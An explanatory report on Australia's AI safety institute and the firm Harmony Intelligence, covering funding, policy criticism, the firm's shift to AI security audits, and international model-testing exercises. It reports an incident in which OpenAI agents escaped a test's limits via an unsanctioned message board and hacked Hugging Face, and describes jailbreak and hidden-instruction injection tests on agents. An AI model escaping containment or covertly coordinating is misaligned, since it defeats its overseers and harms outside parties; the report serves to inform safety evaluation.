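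The Australian institute's budget averages about $7.5 million a year, roughly a sixteenth of the British institute's. Dudley-Nicholson, in *AI on a budget*, compared it with $120 million a year for the British institute and $50 million over five years for the Canadian one. Pocock criticised the gap at a Senate hearing in 2026, and Tim Ayres, the industry minister, answered that the institute's capability would grow over time.

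The institute's early work is close to what Good Ancestors had proposed. In his July 2026 speech *AI Safety Forum*, Charlton said that the institute had begun testing frontier models with technical partners in its first month. It had signed agreements with its British and Canadian counterparts in May, and had two research projects under way. One, with the Gradient Institute, studies what can go wrong when many AI agents interact, such as one agent passing malicious instructions to the next. The other, led by the national science agency CSIRO, studies how people can oversee and check very capable systems. The institute also has memorandums of understanding with frontier AI laboratories, which could help it get access to models.

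Critics mostly wanted the government to do more, and sooner. Dudley-Nicholson and Garbutt-Young reported in *'Deceiving' AI tech to be expanded in Australia* that Ed Husic, the former technology minister, welcomed the July announcements but said the government had let twelve months go by. *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (Weatherall, 2026) called for more ambition. The Strategist's *AI's national-security risks are falling through the gaps* discussed a survey in which between 78% and 93% of experts, depending on the risk, rated current government measures inadequate.

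Pour's former co-host, Jay, was among the critics. In his letter, *A Response To The Australian Government's Response To The Senate AI Report*, he accused the government of ignoring physical safety risks and moving far too slowly, though he hoped the institute would improve matters. Jay wrote for himself, so the letter is not evidence that Pour was equally dissatisfied.

In August 2026 the government backed an opposition plan for a new joint parliamentary committee on AI. The committee will examine whether existing laws are adequate, according to the Liberal Party's *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*.

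### The risks since 2024

Evidence for the four dangers Harmony listed in August 2024 has developed unevenly. Election manipulation has so far been milder than many people feared. The Senate committee concluded that AI had no significant effect on the 2024 American election, and an Australian taskforce found that AI did not interfere with the running of Australia's 2025 election. On biological weapons, the Australian Government response describes no attack, but it does describe preparations, including a group of agencies working on synthetic biology and AI.

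Harmony had listed the other two dangers, cyberattacks and loss of control, separately, but they occurred together in July 2026. The UK Parliament's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the British minister for AI, describes how several OpenAI agents got around the limits their developer had set for a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board. They then hacked Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share models and data.

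The incident strongly supports Pour's first step. Two years after he warned about the next generation of models, agents built on newer models did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. It fell well short of the catastrophe in his last sentence, because it harmed one platform rather than a whole society.

It also complicates the case for testing. Charlton argued that same month for dealing with such behaviour "while it's still confined to the testing lab", but in this case the agents got out of a test. An evaluator who gives a capable model real tools needs to contain it securely, because a weak test environment can itself put outsiders at risk. Australia's institute could raise this with OpenAI or offer to inspect its precautions, but it is not a regulator and could not order the company to change them.

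## How Harmony Intelligence presented itself and what work it did

### From testing models to auditing web applications

Harmony Intelligence started out testing AI models for dangerous abilities. Its undated hiring post for a founding research engineer offered work on measuring what models could do in cybersecurity, biosecurity, persuasion and self-replication (copying themselves to other computers). The post mentions one published paper, while Pour counted two in October 2024, so the post is probably older. The August 2024 company description attached to the Australians for AI Safety press release has nearly the same list but names harms instead of abilities, with election manipulation in place of persuasion and loss of control in place of self-replication.

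In his October 2024 talk, Pour said the company was "focused exclusively on catastrophic risk evals, red-teaming and audit". Its four research engineers had worked with two AI laboratories, a government and a research grant-maker, none of which he named. Most of that work concerned cybersecurity and model autonomy, meaning how well a model can act without human help. The company's pitch also included biological weapons and elections, but these were probably a small part of its work.

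The exclusive focus lasted less than five months. In its March 2025 funding announcement, Harmony Intelligence called itself a builder of "defensive AI products" and said it was developing an automated penetration tester, a program that attacks a customer's systems with permission to find security flaws before criminals do. It still offered to test models for laboratories and governments, but the new funding was for the product. In the interview with *The Australian* that Stockhead reprinted, Pour said he planned to release the tester within six months and was already working with some early customers.

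The product also changed. In 2025, Pour promoted its speed, saying the system would run continuously and find a new security hole within minutes of a customer accidentally opening it. Browne argued that only AI-powered defences could move faster than AI-powered attacks. By April 2026, CybersecTools listed a managed audit in which an AI agent reads the customer's code and Harmony's own security experts check what it finds. The stated purpose of the human check is to reduce noise, which suggests that the agent alone raised too many false alarms. But checking takes time, and a finished audit will not catch flaws the customer introduces later.

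Harmony kept most of its mission statement through all this. Its careers page and its listing on the jobs site Built In both open with the safe flourishing of humanity. On the careers page, Harmony then invites applicants to "help steer transformative AI in a safe and positive direction". In the Built In listing, which was online in November 2025, it invites them to build "the effective defenses humanity will need". Steering AI means influencing how developers build it, whereas building defenses means taking the technology as given and protecting people from it. The careers page is undated, so it is unclear which wording came first, but the steering language fits the company's earlier work better.

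Other directories were slower to update their descriptions of Harmony. In March 2026 the job board of Airtree, Harmony's lead investor, still described it as an "AI safety research and engineering company" that was starting with catastrophic risk evaluations. The Org uses the same label. Founder Lodge, a site that tracks start-up funding, has a newer version of Pour's biography that calls Harmony "a defensive AI company". Safety language in a 2026 listing is therefore poor evidence that Harmony was still selling evaluations. Pour's own profile is better evidence, and in early 2026 it described him as selling AI-assisted security audits.

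Harmony and Pour have each given a reason for the focus on cybersecurity. On its careers page, Harmony describes "a tectonic shift due to AI" in the field and calls protection from cyberattacks necessary for a safe future. Pour told *The Australian* that cybersecurity was "the first part" of a larger problem, the need for new tools and institutions in a world where threats change faster. These reasons explain why cyberattacks matter, but not why Harmony moved away from testing models for the other dangers it had listed. Auditing an online shop protects the shop and its customers, but it doesn't help a government find out whether the next frontier model could help someone make a pathogen.

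### The joint testing exercises

The best outside evidence of Harmony's evaluation work comes from the Australian government, which used the company's expertise in two exercises run by an international network of AI safety institutes. Both exercises were mainly meant to improve testing methods.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the first of these, which tested whether a model that behaves safely in English also does so in other languages. The testers took about 700 English prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards). They translated the prompts into nine more languages, including French and Telugu, although some languages got only part of the set. Two models with downloadable weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, answered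 the prompts. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people then checked its judgements.

Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English. On average, people accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's, and every language came within roughly 10 to 15% of the English result. The weak point was jailbreaking, where at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of the prompts in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in their best other language.

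The AI judge was less reliable than these averages suggest. It disagreed with the human checkers on 18.9% of Japanese answers and 15% of Telugu ones, usually because the model had opened with a warning but then given the harmful information, and the judge had rated the answer safe because of the warning. A developer who relied on such a judge would overestimate how safe its model was. The numbers are rough because Vij and colleagues ran the test only once per language and used few annotators.

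The second exercise covered AI agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two sets of tests. In the first, two agents each received 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly criminal, some were harmless but led the agent to a file or web page containing a hidden malicious instruction, and some were vague enough that a careless agent might leak a password. The agents passed 46% and 23% of the tasks on average, well below the scores in the earlier exercise, where the models only had to answer questions.

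The rest included refusals of harmless requests and failures to get tools to work, as well as dangerous acts. An agent could also appear safe because it was incompetent. Canada's testers found that hidden instructions were less effective in Farsi than in English, and traced this to the agents' trouble running the translated tools. They expected safety in Farsi to get worse as the models improved. The Farsi result illustrates a problem Pour had raised in his October 2024 talk, when he said it was exceedingly rare for evaluations to measure what they claim to measure.

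In the second set, Britain, the European Union and Australia tested whether two other models could solve hacking puzzles, 40 at professional level and 79 easier ones. They gave each model ten attempts per puzzle, then varied the settings. Changing the instructions or removing a tool made no significant difference, and doubling the amount of text a model could process added almost no successes. Repeated attempts were more important. One model solved 45 of the 79 easier puzzles on some attempts and failed them on others, so a single attempt would have been misleading for more than half of them.

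Faults in the test environment, such as missing files, appeared in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. Seah and colleagues warn that this may have made the models look less capable than they were. They also contradict themselves about temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. In their statistical analysis, Model E gets worse as temperature rises while Model F holds steady, but they reverse the two models in their closing recommendations.

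Harmony's part in these exercises is hard to establish. In the language exercise, Australia repeated the Mandarin tests to see whether the computing set-up affected the results. In the agents exercise, Australia also checked the English annotations, translated tasks and analysed records of the hacking attempts, according to *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by Britain's AI Security Institute. Harmony could have helped with any of this, though the hacking tests would have suited it best.

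Government records conflict on whether Harmony took part in the agents exercise. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources credits the same five organisations, including Harmony, on its pages about the language exercise and the agents exercise. But its news item about the network's July 2025 meeting in Vancouver credits only four for the agents exercise, without Harmony. The department may have left Harmony out of the news item by mistake, or it may have copied the list of five from one page to the other. *The Australian* named five members of Harmony's team in 2025 (Pour, Browne, Chris Mathwin, Collin Gray and James Dao), and none of them is listed as a contributor to either report. Other staff may have taken part, or the company may only have given advice.

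Harmony's March 2025 announcement claimed that it had supported the network "with cybersecurity testing of frontier models". This description fits the agents exercise better than the language one. The agents results came out four months after the announcement, but the work may have started before March. Harmony very probably helped Australia with at least one of the exercises, but how much it did is unknown.

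### Papers and expert review

Pour told the October 2024 audience that Harmony had published two papers, one of them on automated red-teaming. The other, written with MIT's FutureTech group, introduced the AI Risk Repository, a database of AI risks that its makers keep up to date. On its careers page, Harmony says the International AI Safety Report, a research review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, cites the two papers nine times.

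The International AI Safety Report also lists Harmony among its industry reviewers for 2025 and 2026. Reviewers comment on drafts, and the writers can accept or reject their comments, so a listing does not mean that the reviewer endorses the finished report or that the report endorses the reviewer's products. It shows that the organisers thought Harmony's comments worth having, and that the company kept some connection with safety research after it turned to security products.

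### Browne and Casper

Two of Pour's podcast guests had professional ties to him. One of them, Browne, appeared twice in the show's first run and became Harmony's co-founder and chief technology officer. He and Pour were old friends and colleagues before the podcast. Browne had been a technical lead at 0x Labs and Edge Analytics, where he built security-critical blockchain systems and machine-learning systems for clients including Google X. That background suits a company that sells AI-assisted security at least as well as one that tests frontier models.

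Stephen Casper, the guest on one of the last two episodes, had also worked with Pour before the interview. In 2023 they co-wrote a red-teaming paper that found weaknesses in the safeguards of commercial AI models. It is almost certainly the automated red-teaming paper that Harmony counts as its own. Neither the funding announcement nor the careers page mentions a role for Casper at the company.

Harmony also hired from the community the podcast covered. CybersecTools lists Kidd's programme, MATS, and Pour's old bootcamp, ARENA, in the team's background. Such overlaps are common in a field this small and don't show that anyone joined because of the podcast.

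### Did Pour's public profile shape the company?

Pour told *The Australian* that he started Harmony because he was concerned about the pace of AI. His sabbatical and the early podcast episodes came before the company, which supports his account. This is good evidence that his views shaped Harmony's first line of work, but not that his public profile did. Harmony was already doing evaluations when he made his best-known appearance, before the Senate committee, so that appearance cannot explain the company's original focus on them.

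The testimony was useful to Harmony afterwards. Pour mentioned it in his October talk, as did the company in its funding announcement and on its careers page. *The Australian* ran a photograph of him at the hearing. The podcast appears in neither company text, although Pour had spent much more time on it. Customers and investors may have cared more about a parliamentary hearing than about a specialist interview show that had ended.

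No investor has publicly cited Pour's podcast or his public views as a reason for investing. Jax Vullinghs, a partner at Airtree, attributed the investment to an arms race in AI security and a team that "combines deep AI and cyber expertise". Zach Brock, the chief executive of Adept AI and another investor, praised the penetration-testing product for using AI's strengths to close the gap between attackers and defenders. Investors rarely mention their doubts in funding publicity, but they have no obvious reason to hide admiration for Pour's public work. No customer has explained why it hired Harmony.

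Demand is a more likely cause of the change in 2025. Only a few laboratories build frontier models, and Pour had complained that nothing obliged them to pay for evaluations. Any business with a web application might buy a security audit. Harmony had also taken money from more than thirty investors, who would normally want a large market. As a public benefit company, it gave its mission equal weight with shareholder returns, but it could still have chosen the larger market, especially if its founders thought better security served the mission.

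Pour's years at Plaid made the change easier. His security team there had defended the company against network breaches and credential stuffing, in which attackers try stolen passwords on one site after another. Buyers of security audits can judge that experience more easily than an opinion about catastrophic risk. Harmony could also reuse some of its engineering, since testing a paying customer's system takes much the same kind of agent as a hacking evaluation.

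The threats in Harmony's funding announcement did not match its product well. The company cited deepfake scams, including the theft of US$25 million from the engineering firm Arup by criminals posing as its executives. The criminals deceived an employee, so a penetration tester that looks for software flaws would probably not have stopped them. The example did make AI-powered crime vivid to investors and reporters, and Pour used it again in his interview with *The Australian*.
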